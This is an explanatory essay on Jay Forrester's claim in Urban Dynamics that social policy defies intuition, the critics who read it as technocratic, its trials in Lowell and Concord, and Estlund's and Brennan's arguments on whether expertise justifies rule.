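# Counterintuitive policy claims as a justification for rule by experts and AI systems

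## Forrester's claim that intuition misleads policymakers

A counterintuitive policy claim is a claim that a policy most people expect to work will fail or do harm, or that a policy they reject will succeed. Examples are the claims that new highways do not change commuting times and that cheap housing makes a city poorer. Such claims are sometimes true, and a government that dismissed them all would repeat avoidable mistakes. If ordinary judgement about policy is unreliable, it can seem to follow that people with better judgement or better instruments should choose the policy. In a newer version of this argument, the adviser is an artificial intelligence (AI) system whose reasoning people cannot check.

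Jay Forrester (1918–2016), an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed a general theory of why policies have "counterintuitive" results. In *Urban Dynamics* (1969) he described a computer simulation of a city in which well-meant programmes for the poor did nothing for them or made them worse off. In 1970 he told a committee of the US Congress that such surprises were normal because people form their intuition in simple situations and then apply it to complicated ones.

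### The mayor in the next office

Forrester began studying cities late and by accident. He trained as an electrical engineer, worked on radar controls during the Second World War and directed the building of Whirlwind, MIT's first general-purpose digital computer, before joining the university's new management school in 1956. According to the System Dynamics Society's *Jay W. Forrester and the History of System Dynamics*, he had come to believe that management held industry back more than engineering did, because social systems are harder to understand and control than physical ones. For the next decade he mostly simulated companies.

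In 1968 John F. Collins, who had been mayor of Boston for eight years, came to MIT as a visiting professor. Because of polio, he needed a building where he could drive up to the lift, and the vacant office in such a building was next to Forrester's. In *The beginning of system dynamics*, a 1989 talk, Forrester recalled that Collins's account of Boston's troubles sounded persuasive but incomplete, as company executives' accounts had. He asked for advisers who knew cities from working in them. Collins, who could still call on almost anyone in Boston politics or business, brought them in on Wednesday afternoons. Forrester built the model from these conversations rather than from statistics.

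System dynamics, the method Forrester brought to the city, simulates a social system as quantities linked by feedback loops, that is, circles of cause in which a change comes back to affect its own source. The modeller lists the quantities that accumulate, which Forrester called levels: the poor population of a district, its old houses, its businesses. Then come the rates that raise or lower each level, such as people arriving and leaving. Each rate depends only on the levels as they stand. The computer repeats one kind of calculation over and over:

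population next year = population this year + arrivals − departures

It does the same for every other level, calculates new rates from the new levels, and repeats the process. Forrester (1970) pointed out in *Social Systems Analysis*, a report to the Science Council of Canada, that a roomful of people could act out such a model by hand, each following the rule for one part, if they could bear the tedium.

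Low-cost housing was Forrester's most disputed case. In his model, poor people move to a district until it is no more attractive overall than the places they come from, so a gain in one respect brings a loss in another. The old houses of a declining district already hold more people than local businesses can employ. Building more cheap housing draws in more poor people and takes up land where employers might have built. Forrester therefore recommended demolishing a small percentage of the most deteriorated housing each year and encouraging industry, the reverse of the policy at the time.

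A toy calculation, far simpler than Forrester's model, illustrates his reasoning. It assumes that poor households keep moving into a district until dwellings per household multiplied by jobs per household equals 1, which is what the rest of the country offers. A district with 125 dwellings and 80 jobs then settles at 100 households (1.25 × 0.8 = 1). If the city builds 55 more dwellings, households arrive until there are 120, with 1.5 dwellings each and only 0.67 jobs. If it instead demolishes 25 of the original dwellings and uses the land for businesses, leaving 100 dwellings and 121 jobs, the district settles at 110 households with 1.1 jobs each. More poor households live there than at the start, they have work, and a housing shortage, rather than unemployment, now limits their number. Forrester reported the same pattern from the full simulation, with the original residents rising into the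 middle-income class.

The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the assumption about why people move. If poor households went wherever there were jobs, regardless of housing, the 55 new dwellings would attract nobody, and the 100 households already there would simply have more space. John Kain of Harvard believed that Forrester overstated the pull of available housing, as The Harvard Crimson reported in *An Answer from the Computer* (1971). In *An Examination of Four Housing Policies for New York City*, Rider (1972) started from Forrester's model and put in the city's own figures on housing stock, rents, operating expenses and returns on capital. He found that restricting new building and demolishing more slum housing would drive the poor out of New York, with little effect on jobs or upward mobility. Rider's result also came from a model, so it does not refute Forrester's,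 but it shows how much the recommendation depends on assumptions about a particular housing market.

### Right about the parts, wrong about the whole

On 7 October 1970, Forrester testified before the Subcommittee on Urban Growth of the House Committee on Banking and Currency. *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (Forrester, 1971), which is based on this testimony, lists four common remedies for declining inner cities: jobs (created by government or reached by bus in the suburbs), training, federal money and low-cost housing. In his simulation, all four ranged from useless to harmful by almost any measure.

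Forrester's explanation starts from mental models, the informal pictures of how things work that people use to make decisions. He observed that nobody has a city in their head, only selected ideas about one. He concluded that every law rests on some model, and that the only choice is which one. He found mental models vague and shifting, and thought people in the same conversation often reason from different ones without noticing. In the companies he studied, staff knew their own goals, the pressures on them and the rules they followed, and could give sensible reasons for what they did, but they misjudged the combined effect of those rules. In simulations, the combination of a firm's known policies was often enough to produce the trouble that the policies were supposed to cure.

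Forrester's best evidence that intuition misleads policymakers is a procedure in which he wrote one person's assumptions about a system into a computer model, revised it until the person agreed with every part, and then ran it. He reported that the simulated system usually did not do what the person expected. The test is well designed because it leaves the assumptions alone, so any error must lie in the person's reasoning from them. But it is a practitioner's report, and he gave the committee no count of how many people he had tried it on or how many had guessed correctly. The procedure also doesn't show whether the assumptions are true, since the computer guarantees only that the consequences follow from them. Forrester accepted that the hypotheses in a computer model may at first be no better than the ones in people's heads.

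Forrester did not think expertise cured this weakness. In the report for Canada, he wrote that even someone well trained in the method who knows every rule in a model does not correctly predict what it will do without running many simulations. He was therefore contrasting unaided minds with simulation. This becomes a contrast between the public and experts only because few people could run the simulations.

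### Three ways in which social systems mislead

Forrester first argues that social systems barely respond to most of the policies people choose. People learn from everyday life that a cause lies close to its effect. His 1995 revision of the paper uses the example of a hot stove, which burns you at once and where you touched it. In a city, the cause of a problem may lie years back and in another part of the system, while something nearby looks like the cause. People see poverty next to bad housing, so they build housing, and in his model the population rises until the benefit is gone.

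Forrester argued that some points in a system are so sensitive that a push there changes a great deal, that people rarely look for them in the right place, and that those who do find one will probably push it the wrong way. His example is again housing, which has a strong effect on a city's economy. Most reformers wanted more housing for the poor, but in his simulation the city did better with less. The claim that people push the wrong way is bolder than his first, since it predicts that intuition will do worse than chance. Forrester supported it with two cases, housing and the rate of industrial investment in a simulation of the world economy. Both came from his own models, so a reader who doubts the models has no separate reason to accept the generalisation.

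The remaining difficulty is time. A policy that improves matters over five to ten years usually makes them worse after that, Forrester argued, and policies with good long-run effects may hurt at first. Voters and officials see the near effects, so they pile one short-run remedy on another until the accumulated damage is beyond repair. (The same delay makes a claim of this kind hard to refute, since disappointing early results are what it predicts.)

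Later in the paper, Forrester adds another trap, in which relieving one symptom causes trouble elsewhere. In one run of his world model, technology cuts the use of natural resources by 75 per cent after 1970. Industry and population keep growing until pollution overwhelms them, and within 20 years the population falls to one-sixth of its peak. He concludes that programmes started for humanitarian reasons can have anti-humanitarian results.

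### Minds unfit for the task, models open to almost anyone

Forrester told the committee that "the human mind is not adapted to interpreting how social systems behave", because people did not need this skill until recently and evolution did not supply it. In his view, discussion does not help much, since a group consensus goes wrong in the same way as a single person. The report for Canada states more bluntly that there is "almost no possibility" of people arriving at effective policies by "judgment, argument, and compromise" alone, and those three activities are most of what a legislature does.

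Yet Forrester also presented modelling as a way of opening policy to argument, because writing assumptions as equations lets anyone dispute what would otherwise stay hidden in someone's head. He wrote that the language of a computer model "can be understood by almost anyone, regardless of educational ...", and kept the sentence in the 1995 revision. In the Canadian report he said that the people a policy will affect should understand it before it takes effect, and that this very often means taking them back through every stage of the analysis. Where simulations of different policies led to different kinds of city, he left the choice to debate about values. He expected the findings to reach secondary schools within a decade or two.

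The public could argue about the assumptions in Forrester's model but had to take the modeller's word for its results. A citizen can read a rule such as "arrivals rise when there is more housing per head" and object to it, as Kain did. But to find out whether a better rule would change the recommendation, she has to run the model, because by Forrester's own account nobody can work that out in their head. At the time that took a large computer (an IBM System/360, according to the MIT thesis *The engineers and the urban system, 1968-1974*) and someone who knew the method. Forrester said that the approach was easy to understand but difficult to practise, that few people had a high level of skill, and that the field did not yet have recognised measures of competence.

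In a 1989 talk, Forrester described lecturing to a group of senior city officials soon after the book appeared. A member of New York's city government, a black man from Harlem, told him that the argument was immoral and one more way to trample on the poor. During a second session the man began to ask questions, and he then insisted on a third. Afterwards he came to Forrester's office with a report that documented how much housing stood empty in each borough and how fast owners were abandoning it. Forrester concluded that the official had held the proof all along but had never put it together. This is Forrester's own account of a single convert. The report could also confirm only part of the case, that housing stood empty. The official still had to rely on the model for the claim that demolition would bring jobs.

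### Advice, authority and technocracy

This section uses four terms that are easy to confuse. Advice is a recommendation that the hearer is free to reject. Epistemic authority is the standing to be believed because you know more. Practical authority is the standing to decide for others and be obeyed. Technocracy is government by technical experts who hold practical authority because of their expertise.

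A car repair shows the difference between advice, epistemic authority and practical authority. A mechanic who tells a driver that his brake pads will not last the winter is giving advice, because he can do as he likes about it. If he believes her without looking at the pads, because she knows brakes and he does not, he grants her epistemic authority. He may still decide to sell the car, or to stop driving and spend the money on rent. An inspector who can order the car off the road has practical authority, even if he knows less about brakes than the mechanic. A town that let its mechanics decide who may drive because they understand cars would be a small technocracy.

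People also use "technocracy" more loosely. According to the encyclopedia entry *Technocracy* (2025), the word first meant rule by technicians, and William Henry Smyth, a Californian engineer, is said to have coined it in 1919. It now covers any arrangement, including central banking, that puts technical criteria above other values and gives experts significant authority. In this sense, a proposal can be technocratic even if it would put no expert in office.

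Forrester knew that talk of "designing" social systems sounded authoritarian. He replied in *The Next Great Frontier*, published in The Systems Thinker, that every law, regulation and company policy is already a partial design, which its makers try out on the whole society without testing it first. This is a fair answer to people who think nobody should design social systems, but it doesn't settle who should design them.

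Advising the subcommittee in 1970, Forrester asked its members to believe his models because the models could do a calculation that the members could not. He held no office and did not ask for one. A few months earlier, in the report for Canada, he had gone a little further and written that ignoring the new methods would in future become "a breach of public trust". He was asking only for a duty to consult models, which would leave decisions with officials. Critics who called his book technocratic thought that his argument led to a duty to follow the models, which would give the decisions to whoever built them.

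## Why critics called Urban Dynamics technocratic

Alexander Wood argues in his 2012 MIT thesis, *The engineers and the urban system, 1968-1974*, that *Urban Dynamics* caused a scandal because of its "implicitly undemocratic premise" that only experts should have the power to decide a city's future. Wood adds that Forrester meant only experts who could use his own method. By Wood's account, some reviewers thought this ridiculous, others thought it frightening, and it prompted many hostile reviews.

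Wood quotes no sentence in which Forrester asks for experts to decide. The passages he relies on are about intuition. Forrester wrote that "intuition alone" could not devise policies to prevent urban decay, and that intuitive remedies in such systems "will be wrong most of the time". A reader can accept both statements and still think that elected officials should choose, after hearing what the modellers found. Wood also assumes that people with poor intuition should hand the decision to people with better tools. He allows for this gap with the word "implicitly", but in his next sentence he writes that Forrester "recommended" giving experts the power. He also overstates the policy, which he describes as destroying every institution meant to help the poor. Forrester proposed demolishing a few per cent of the worst housing each year and attracting employers.

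Wood reports that Harvey Simmons, in the 1973 *Futures* article "System Dynamics and Technocracy", compared Forrester with some irony to Howard Scott, the engineer who led the Technocracy movement of the 1930s. The movement wanted scientists and engineers to replace politicians and businesspeople in running the economy. Like Scott, Forrester was an engineer who trusted technical analysis of a whole society more than political bargaining. But Forrester offered officials a tool and left them in their jobs, so the comparison fits his confidence in technical analysis better than it fits his proposals.

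### Hoos and Fleisher on the evidence

Most of the other reviewers Wood quotes attacked the book's science and did not mention democracy. Their objections matter here because Forrester deserved to be believed only if he knew more than the people he wanted to correct.

Ida Hoos, a critic of systems analysis in government, objected in 1972 that Forrester's way of comparing policies was itself intuitive. She wrote that he judged one policy desirable and another undesirable without explaining on what basis. The three outcomes for the toy district in the previous section illustrate her point.

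| Policy | Poor households | Dwellings per household | Jobs per household |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 100 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| Build 55 dwellings | 120 | 1.50 | 0.67 |
| Demolish 25 dwellings, use the land for business | 110 | 0.91 | 1.10 |

Building gives each household the most space and shelters the most people, while demolition gives each household the most work. The calculation does not show which is better. The three outcomes tie on the measure that guides households' moves, since the two ratios multiply to 1 in every row. Someone who prefers demolition must think jobs matter more than space, perhaps because work leads people out of poverty. That may well be right, and Forrester's full simulation did include a path from poverty into better-paid work. But ranking jobs above space is a judgement about what is good for poor people, not something the computer calculated.

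Forrester had already conceded this point in the 1970 report for Canada, writing that the desirability of a social system has many dimensions and that a single criterion can seldom be established. But he also claimed that the usual remedies failed by almost any measure, and if a policy does worse on every measure, nobody has to weigh the measures against each other. This is a good defence of his case against existing programmes. It is a weaker defence of demolition, which adds jobs but reduces housing.

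Aaron Fleisher, who taught urban planning at MIT, complained in a 1971 review that *Urban Dynamics* cited no data to support the influences it described, and called the book "entirely groundless". Forrester had simulated 250 years of an imaginary city on a fixed area of land. The city grew, then stagnated from about year 150. Wood writes that Forrester used no empirical evidence to build the model and relied on John Collins, a former mayor who worked in the next office, to vouch for its accuracy. James Hester, who studied models of urban growth at MIT's Urban Systems Laboratory, with which Forrester was also associated, concluded that his own results "invalidate the specific policy conclusions reached by Forrester". A gentler reviewer compared the book to an early treatise in chemistry or physics.

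The lack of data was deliberate. Forrester held that people already have enough information about their social systems, and that a model's structure matters much more than its exact numbers. Featherston and Doolan, in *A Critical Review of the Criticisms of System Dynamics*, defend this approach on the grounds that modellers want to explain why a pattern arises rather than reproduce past figures, and that they gain confidence in a model by putting it through many different tests. But they also report that practitioners still disagree about the role of historical data, and they count this among the criticisms that remain relevant.

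Their defence answers a critic who expects a model to match the historical record year by year, but Fleisher wanted more basic evidence that the parts of a city influence each other as Forrester assumed. If cheap housing attracts poor families only weakly, the argument for demolishing it largely disappears, however well the modeller understands feedback.

When asked for proof, Forrester replied that nobody can prove any theory, and that people use a model because they trust it more than the alternatives. He added that a skilled modeller can easily build one that people trust far more than their own mental models. This should worry an official who cannot check the model, because a wrong model built with equal skill might win the same trust.

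### Whose assumptions went into the model

According to Wood, the advisers Collins brought in were real-estate developers and businessmen who had helped him rebuild Boston. They thought a city government's main purpose was to promote economic growth, and they had a low opinion of the War on Poverty, President Lyndon Johnson's programmes for the poor. Under Collins, nearly half of Boston's population lived in areas marked for redevelopment. In June 1967, Collins's last year in office, members of Mothers for Adequate Welfare locked themselves into a welfare office in Roxbury, a poor district, to protest about their treatment. Collins called in the police, a riot followed, and the police arrested nearly 200 people.

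Forrester's reliance on these advisers affects how far his model's assumptions can be trusted, though it doesn't make the model wrong. Developers may know a good deal about why firms leave a city, but Forrester also asked his advisers why poor people move and what they need, and neither he nor Wood mentions a tenant among them. According to Wood, Forrester also consulted Collins on what an ideal city would be, and adjusted the model until he found policies that produced it. So the mayor's circle had some say over the model's goal as well as its account of how cities work.

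A more recent criticism concerns the diagrams in *Urban Dynamics*. The main one is a grid of nine boxes, with a row each for business, housing and labour. Valve symbols represent rates, such as the rate at which workers' housing decays into housing for the "underemployed", Forrester's term for the poorest group. Every box and valve looks alike, and the equations are elsewhere. Critics argue that this uniform, technical look disguised political choices as facts about cities. In the diagram, only the housing of the poorest is demolished, and homes for workers and managers must decline into that category first. Forrester gave the poorest group's housing a normal life of 50 years, so 2 per cent disappears each year before any policy begins. A cheap housing programme has its own valve on the main diagram, while programmes for workers' and managers' housing appear only in detailed diagrams later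 in the book. Managers, unlike labourers, cannot fall into the class below them.

The critics are probably right about the effect on a hurried reader. They are less convincing when they suggest that Forrester was hiding something, because he published the equations in an appendix, and anyone who looks at the picture for a minute can see that managers never lose their rank. The bigger problem is that the model has no neighbourhoods, suburbs or racial discrimination, so nobody could use it to find out whether opening the suburbs to poor black families would help them more than demolition would. Forrester maintained that anything a person can state can be put into a model. That is true in principle, but in 1969 few people outside his group were able to do it.

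### Moynihan and the Nixon White House

Forrester's argument soon reached Washington. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a former director of the Joint Center for Urban Studies run by MIT and Harvard, was President Richard Nixon's adviser on urban affairs. On 14 February 1969, less than a month into the new administration, he wrote to Forrester that he had been reading *Urban Dynamics* "with the utmost interest", and asked whether Forrester could talk to his staff about the findings and possible federal responses. Wood found the letter in Forrester's papers, in a folder labelled "Moynihan - Washington, Mar. 20, 1969". The label suggests that a meeting took place but doesn't show what came of it. That October, Moynihan told a symposium of the National Academy of Engineering that federal urban policy had usually rested on common sense, in an area where common sense "can be notoriously misleading".

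Wood also writes that Moynihan circulated the book throughout the White House. He then offers an interpretation: it "appears" that Moynihan cared about Forrester's conclusions and not about how he had reached them, and that the administration was looking for ways to discredit Johnson's programmes. Both claims are plausible, but Moynihan had his own reasons for doubting those programmes, having published a harsh critique of one of them, and Nixon could attack them without a simulation. Wood traces no cut in a federal programme to *Urban Dynamics*, and he names the recession that began in 1973 as one cause of the government's later retreat from the cities. The record shows that a senior official welcomed the argument and repeated part of it in public, but not that it changed a policy.

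If Urban Dynamics did have an effect, it was an odd one for a technocratic work. Wood writes that the book provided a justification for abandoning the cities to market forces. A government that acts on that advice withdraws and leaves the outcome to landlords, employers and people looking for housing, so engineers gain no power. Moynihan cast doubt on what earlier governments had done by arguing that common sense misleads. It is much easier to use the claim this way than to use it to choose what to do instead.

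### Lowell

The Nixon administration's Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) also granted Forrester's group $210,000 to test whether the model was valid. Meanwhile, the group applied the model in Lowell, a decaying Massachusetts mill town with persistent unemployment of 12 per cent. Louis Edward Alfeld (1995), who directed the group's urban work, recounts these efforts in *Urban dynamics: the first fifty years*.

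HUD insisted on an advisory committee that included some of the book's harshest critics. Its members came from universities and city governments, and they wanted published data or solid literature behind each relationship in the model. There was little of either, so they rejected practically everything. When Alfeld's team invited them to propose other hypotheses for testing, HUD rightly answered that a critic's failure to correct a weak hypothesis is no evidence that it should stand. Forrester replied in 1973 that he regretted the members had not spent more time with his group, and that their objections assumed the practices of other kinds of modelling.

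Donella Meadows, a system dynamics modeller at Dartmouth College, offers a more even-handed explanation of such disputes in *The Unavoidable A Priori*. She argues that every modelling method rests on assumptions its users seldom state and suits only some policy problems, and that modellers misunderstand one another and their clients when they forget this. Alfeld describes the HUD committee as trained in econometrics, which estimates relationships statistically from past data. On Meadows's account, the dispute over Lowell was between two schools of experts and had little to do with the public's intuition.

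The committee members also had no practical way to test their own hypotheses on the model, which ran on a mainframe computer, and they refused to rely on the modellers to interpret it for them. Although they were specialists in urban policy with a government department behind them, they were little better able to check the model than an ordinary citizen of Lowell.

The city's politicians were friendlier. Alfeld reports that they embraced one of the model's ideas, that an old city needs all the land that might provide jobs. A defence firm that had built a factory there lost its contract and lent the empty building to the school board, which used it as a high school for a year. The firm offered to sell it at a bargain price, but the board refused, explaining in public that the city needed jobs more than cheap classrooms. Six months later Wang, a manufacturer, bought the building and moved 1,000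 jobs into it.

Keeping a factory for industry is hardly counterintuitive, and if Wang had not come, the board would have lost a cheap school and gained nothing. Alfeld admits that nobody could separate the model's effect from everything else that influenced Lowell's decisions, but he still says it helped: "We who worked there know that it did." HUD concluded that the group had nothing to offer.

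Lowell also never adopted the book's most disputed remedy, demolishing slum housing. The council gave existing firms incentives to refurbish their buildings and enforced the building code to slow the decay of housing. In 1972 it had rejected a plan to tear down slum housing for a highway and commercial buildings, after strong protests from residents who remembered how an earlier road had displaced their neighbours. Some people suspected that the MIT project was a pretext for another attempt. Forrester's group could only advise the council, which could refuse demolition whatever the model implied.

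In Concord, a prosperous town nearby where both Forrester and Alfeld lived, laypeople used the method themselves. Several prominent residents wanted to stop the town from growing, and in the early 1970s Alfeld met with them every two weeks to work through very simple models. Alfeld writes that most of them learned the models well enough to argue about the consequences for planning, without trying to master the theory. The town then bought up building plots along its scenic roads and limited the expansion of its utilities. Its population rose only from 15,000 in 1970 to 16,500 in 1990, and a three-bedroom house that had sold for $42,500 was worth over $300,000.

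The case counts against the idea that only specialists can use system dynamics, and it also shows who is likely to have time to use it. Alfeld himself describes the participants as a small group of influential citizens and remarks that only newcomers bore the burden of stopping growth. The participants had learned from Forrester's theory that available housing attracts people, and they used it to keep people out.

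### The professor who did not care

In a 1989 talk, Forrester recalled a different kind of opposition to *Urban Dynamics* from a full professor of social science at MIT, who told him, "I don't care whether you're right or wrong, the results are unacceptable." He commented, "So much for academic objectivity!" *How the Urban Decay Crisis Was Solved*, a page on an activist website, reprints a long extract from the talk.

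Forrester had a point if the professor was refusing to look at evidence about what cheap housing does to a city. But someone might also believe that a government should not pull down poor people's homes even if the district prospers as a result, just as someone might oppose a medical experiment on unwilling patients however useful the findings. That objection is a judgement about values, so being right about the consequences does not answer it. Forrester had said that such judgements belonged in the debate over what the simulations showed. He did not name the professor or say what came before the remark, so readers cannot tell which kind of objection it was.

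Other colleagues told Forrester that city officials and the residents of poor areas would never accept his ideas. He answered that these were the two groups he could count on for support, if they came close enough to the ideas to understand them. He estimated that this took three to five hours, during which officials and black residents of the inner city grew steadily angrier and would have walked out if they had not been a captive audience. His main example was a Harlem official he had won over. Two years later Forrester sent a journalist to interview the man, who said that MIT had "the only solution" to the urban problem.

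These stories are some evidence that the argument could persuade hostile listeners, such as the one from Harlem, but they are weak evidence that the poor supported it. Forrester did not report how many people heard him out or how many of them agreed, and listeners who are free to leave are more likely to stay if they are already starting to agree. He mentions no session at which they also heard from a critic such as Hester. The protesters in Lowell, who faced losing their homes and were not taking a course, reached the opposite view.

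### What Forrester left for the public to do

Forrester gave the Canadians a seven-step procedure. The investigator clarifies the purpose of the study, observes the system, works out its structure, writes the equations, runs the simulation, designs a better policy and puts it into effect. People who know the system from inside supply information in the second step. The people the policy will affect come in at the seventh, when the modeller already has a policy to recommend. Because the policy will often contradict "folklore and conventional wisdom", Forrester thought these people would need an extensive educational programme before it was carried out. He did not say what should happen if they understood the policy and still did not want it.

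The charge of technocracy has some force because Forrester treated public consent mainly as something that good teaching would produce. Citizens who wanted to influence the policy, and not just understand it, would have had to be there when he chose the study's purpose and assumptions, and at that stage he was listening to the former mayor and his associates. Wood's version, that only experts should decide, does not match what Forrester published or what happened to his advice. HUD turned down his model, Lowell's council took the parts it liked, and Forrester thought that experts' unaided judgement about complex systems was as poor as anyone else's.

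Forrester sometimes went further in private. In notes written after a 1970 conference in Bellagio, Italy, he complained that "a tradition requiring equality to all persons" handicapped social experiment. He proposed letting a city operate as an experimental social system, exempt where necessary from certain national laws until someone could evaluate the results. A legislature would presumably have had to grant the exemption, so even this was not rule by engineers. But the city's residents would have lost protections that other Americans kept, while the experimenters found out which policy worked.

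## From "the public is wrong" to "experts should decide"

Forrester claimed that people misjudge complex systems, and his critics took him to mean that experts should choose for them. He never wrote down the step between these two claims, and whether *Urban Dynamics* was technocratic depends on it. An argument from the first claim to the second needs five premises. Let X be a policy question, such as whether cheap housing helps a poor district.

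1. The public makes systematic errors about X.
2. The expert makes fewer errors about X.
3. The public and the expert agree on the goal.
4. Nobody can persuade the public in time.
5. Whoever knows better should decide.

Therefore, the expert should decide X.

The errors have to be systematic because random ones tend to cancel out. Suppose 1,000 people vote on a question and 900 of them are guessing. If the guesses split evenly, the 100 people who know the answer win the vote for their side by 550 to 450. If a shared misconception splits the guessers 520 to 380 in favour of the wrong answer, the informed voters lose by 520 to 480. Forrester's claim concerns this more worrying kind of error, since he thought people share an intuition learned from simple systems.

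The argument requires the expert and the public to share a goal, because an expert who predicts perfectly but wants something else will pick the wrong policy by the public's standards. It also requires that there be too little time to explain, because if the expert can make her case before the deadline, the public can decide well by itself. The argument's warrant, the premise that connects its evidence to its conclusion, is that whoever knows better should decide. The other premises concern what people know, want and can learn, so they could all be true even if the decision should stay with voters.

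### What Forrester said and what his critics added

In the 1970 report for Canada, Forrester wrote that the average person, even after a full explanation of how a system is built, will more often than not propose remedies that fail or backfire. In the 1971 paper, he called his models, though not experts as such, "far superior to the intuitive models in our heads", but added that a model is only as good as the expertise behind it. An expert who calculates correctly from a false assumption about why people move can still do worse than a resident who guesses, so only a track record can show that experts err less.

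The argument needs experts to be able to set a city's goals, and Forrester mostly denied that they could. He told the Canadians that each city must arrive at its own goals and that no set of goals would suit every kind of person. In his theory, newcomers arrive until a city is no more attractive than anywhere else, so a city has to choose something unpleasant to keep them out. The options he listed were a housing shortage, high tolls and fares, a green belt closed to building, or a high tax on each individual that pays for good schools. A tax per head falls hardest on the poor, and tolls fall hardest on people who live far from their work. A model might forecast how each option would affect the city's population, but residents who would bear different burdens have no reason to agree on one.

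He added that democracies are not well adapted to developing goals that favour one part of the population over another. This complaint about democracy concerns conflicting interests rather than public ignorance. Knowing a policy's consequences does not settle whose interests should come first.

Forrester was optimistic that the public would come round in time on housing, but gloomier about the world economy. In one run of his world model, population stabilised and the quality of life rose by about half after changes in 1970 that included cutting the normal rate of investment by 40 per cent, the birth rate by 50 per cent and food production by 20 per cent. In the 1995 revision of the paper, Forrester wrote that people were unlikely to accept the lower investment and food production without years of argument, "perhaps more years than are available". Someone who believes that has a motive to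 act without persuading the public, but Forrester called for research and education.

Forrester never wrote that whoever knows better should decide. At most he gave officials a duty to consult models. Alexander Wood read the book as implicitly assuming that only experts should decide a city's future, but Wood added that assumption himself. Anyone who reads Forrester this way must also assume that a city's residents share a goal and that persuading them takes too long. Still, an official who accepted everything Forrester did say might easily add these assumptions without noticing, so they need to be tested on their merits.

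### Estlund's question to the expert

David Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University, has given the best-known reason for rejecting the step from knowing better to ruling. He writes about epistocracy, a form of government that distributes political power according to knowledge. In a 2006 exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan in the online magazine Cato Unbound, he called this step the "expert/boss fallacy" and answered it with the question, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

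Estlund considers one possible answer, the principle that whoever actually knows best may make and enforce the laws. Under this principle, Catholics would have a right to rule if their beliefs were correct. If they were powerful enough, nobody else would have to agree that they were correct. He thinks the principle is no better when applied to economists, and it is hard to see how applying it to modellers would change the result.

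The warrant also doesn't show that the expert should decide alone, for a reason Estlund takes from Aristotle in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003). The best performer on a test would score higher in a team with the next best, even though each new member lowers the team's average ability. Likewise, a modeller should do better working with people who know which buildings stand empty. But Estlund points out that this supports only consultation, because the wise could listen to everyone and then vote among themselves. Forrester came close to doing this, gathering information from insiders at the start and returning to the residents once he had a policy.

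In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund explained that the question of what makes someone boss sometimes has a satisfactory answer. He requires political authority to be justifiable to all "qualified" points of view, though not to everybody. When the answer is expertise, people with qualified views must be able to accept the claim of expertise. He doesn't draw the exact boundary, but a mistaken objection can still be qualified, and an objection is not qualified just because someone makes it. People who reject an arrangement because it does not make them king, or because it gives too much power to the fairies, have no qualified objection. People who deny that the pope has special moral knowledge do have one, even if he has that knowledge.

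Estlund applies this requirement to a proposal by John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century philosopher, who wanted every citizen to have at least one vote and the highly educated to have several. Estlund grants that a well-educated population will tend to govern itself more wisely. But giving educated people more votes may not improve government, because they may share some trait that does more harm than their education does good. For example, if the people who sought an education were more racist than others, and remained so, their racism might cancel out the benefit of what they had learned. Caplan had allowed for race, class, gender and religion in his research on voters and economists. Estlund replies that a reasonable citizen could still worry about other distorting traits that nobody yet knows to look for, though he does not claim that such traits exist.

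Forrester's group would have failed this requirement in Lowell. A resident who doubted its expertise could cite James Hester and Aaron Fleisher, both at MIT, so her doubt was neither crazy nor vicious. She could also point to a possible source of bias, since Forrester had learned about cities mainly from developers and businessmen. A long public record of correct forecasts might eventually have made it unreasonable to doubt the group's predictions, but not its judgement about what a city owes its poor.

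Caplan answered that majorities boss people around too. In *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he wrote that a panel of economists that blocks a tariff mostly stops the majority from bossing consumers. He added that if it is arrogant to rule others because you know better, it must be more arrogant to rule them when you don't. Estlund accepts that majorities boss people, but *Epistocratic Paternalism* (2019) explores one difference that might matter, which is that in a democracy nobody has legal power over another person that the other lacks in return. The panel does have such power, because consumers and the tariff's supporters have no vote on the panel. Estlund hypothesizes that people have a right not to be subjected to this one-sided power.

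Even this right might have exceptions. Adults may overrule a young child whose competence falls below some threshold to prevent a serious mistake, but they may not overrule a competent neighbour merely because they are a little wiser. Estlund says defenders of democracy must explain why a large enough gap in competence doesn't justify epistocracy as it justifies overruling the child. For cases like Forrester's, part of the answer is that nearly everyone is on the same side of the gap, since by Forrester's account even trained modellers guess badly without a simulation. A government could therefore narrow the gap by giving the public's representatives the simulation and somebody independent to run it, which HUD's advisers lacked in the Lowell project.

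Mulligan argues that the kind of objection Estlund's requirement allows would defeat democracy and every other plausible arrangement as well, and concludes that public reason theorists need a better definition of a "reasonable" objection. *Estlund on Epistocracy*, a critical study, argues that Estlund has not blocked every form of epistocratic argument. Mulligan's criticism is serious when choosing a whole constitution, since some reasonable person will object to any of them. It matters less when a group asks to be obeyed on one policy solely because of its knowledge, since reasonable doubt about that knowledge removes the only reason it gives.

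### Brennan and the right to a competent decision

The political philosopher Jason Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, agrees that expertise does not give anyone the right to rule. A nutritionist who knows which diet would be good for you has no right to force you to follow it. Brennan instead defends a moderate epistocracy on the grounds that nobody is entitled to impose incompetent rulers on other people.

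Brennan models his argument on criminal trials. He imagines a jury that ignores the evidence, another that relies on bizarre conspiracy theories, and a Christian jury that convicts a man for being a Muslim. He argues that none of them has any authority over the defendant, and that a government would treat the defendant unjustly if it knowingly enforced their verdicts. From this he derives a competence principle, under which it is unjust to take people's life, liberty or property, or to alter their prospects significantly, by force, as the result of an incompetent or morally unreasonable decision. He applies the principle to police, judges, officials and finally voters, who choose everyone else's rulers. In an electorate of *n* people, each voter holds 1/*n* of the power, and Brennan asks what entitles his fellow citizens to that share of power over him.

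One remedy Brennan discusses is to make people pass an exam before they vote. He concedes that this would breach Estlund's requirement, which he also accepts. Reasonable people would disagree about the pass mark, and the exam would fail some competent voters. His example is Sally, who knows nothing about the candidates but votes as her sister recommends, because she knows that her sister is clever, reasonable and informed about them. Brennan concludes that universal and restricted voting are both unjust, but that restricted voting is less so and would probably bring better results, though nobody knows for sure.

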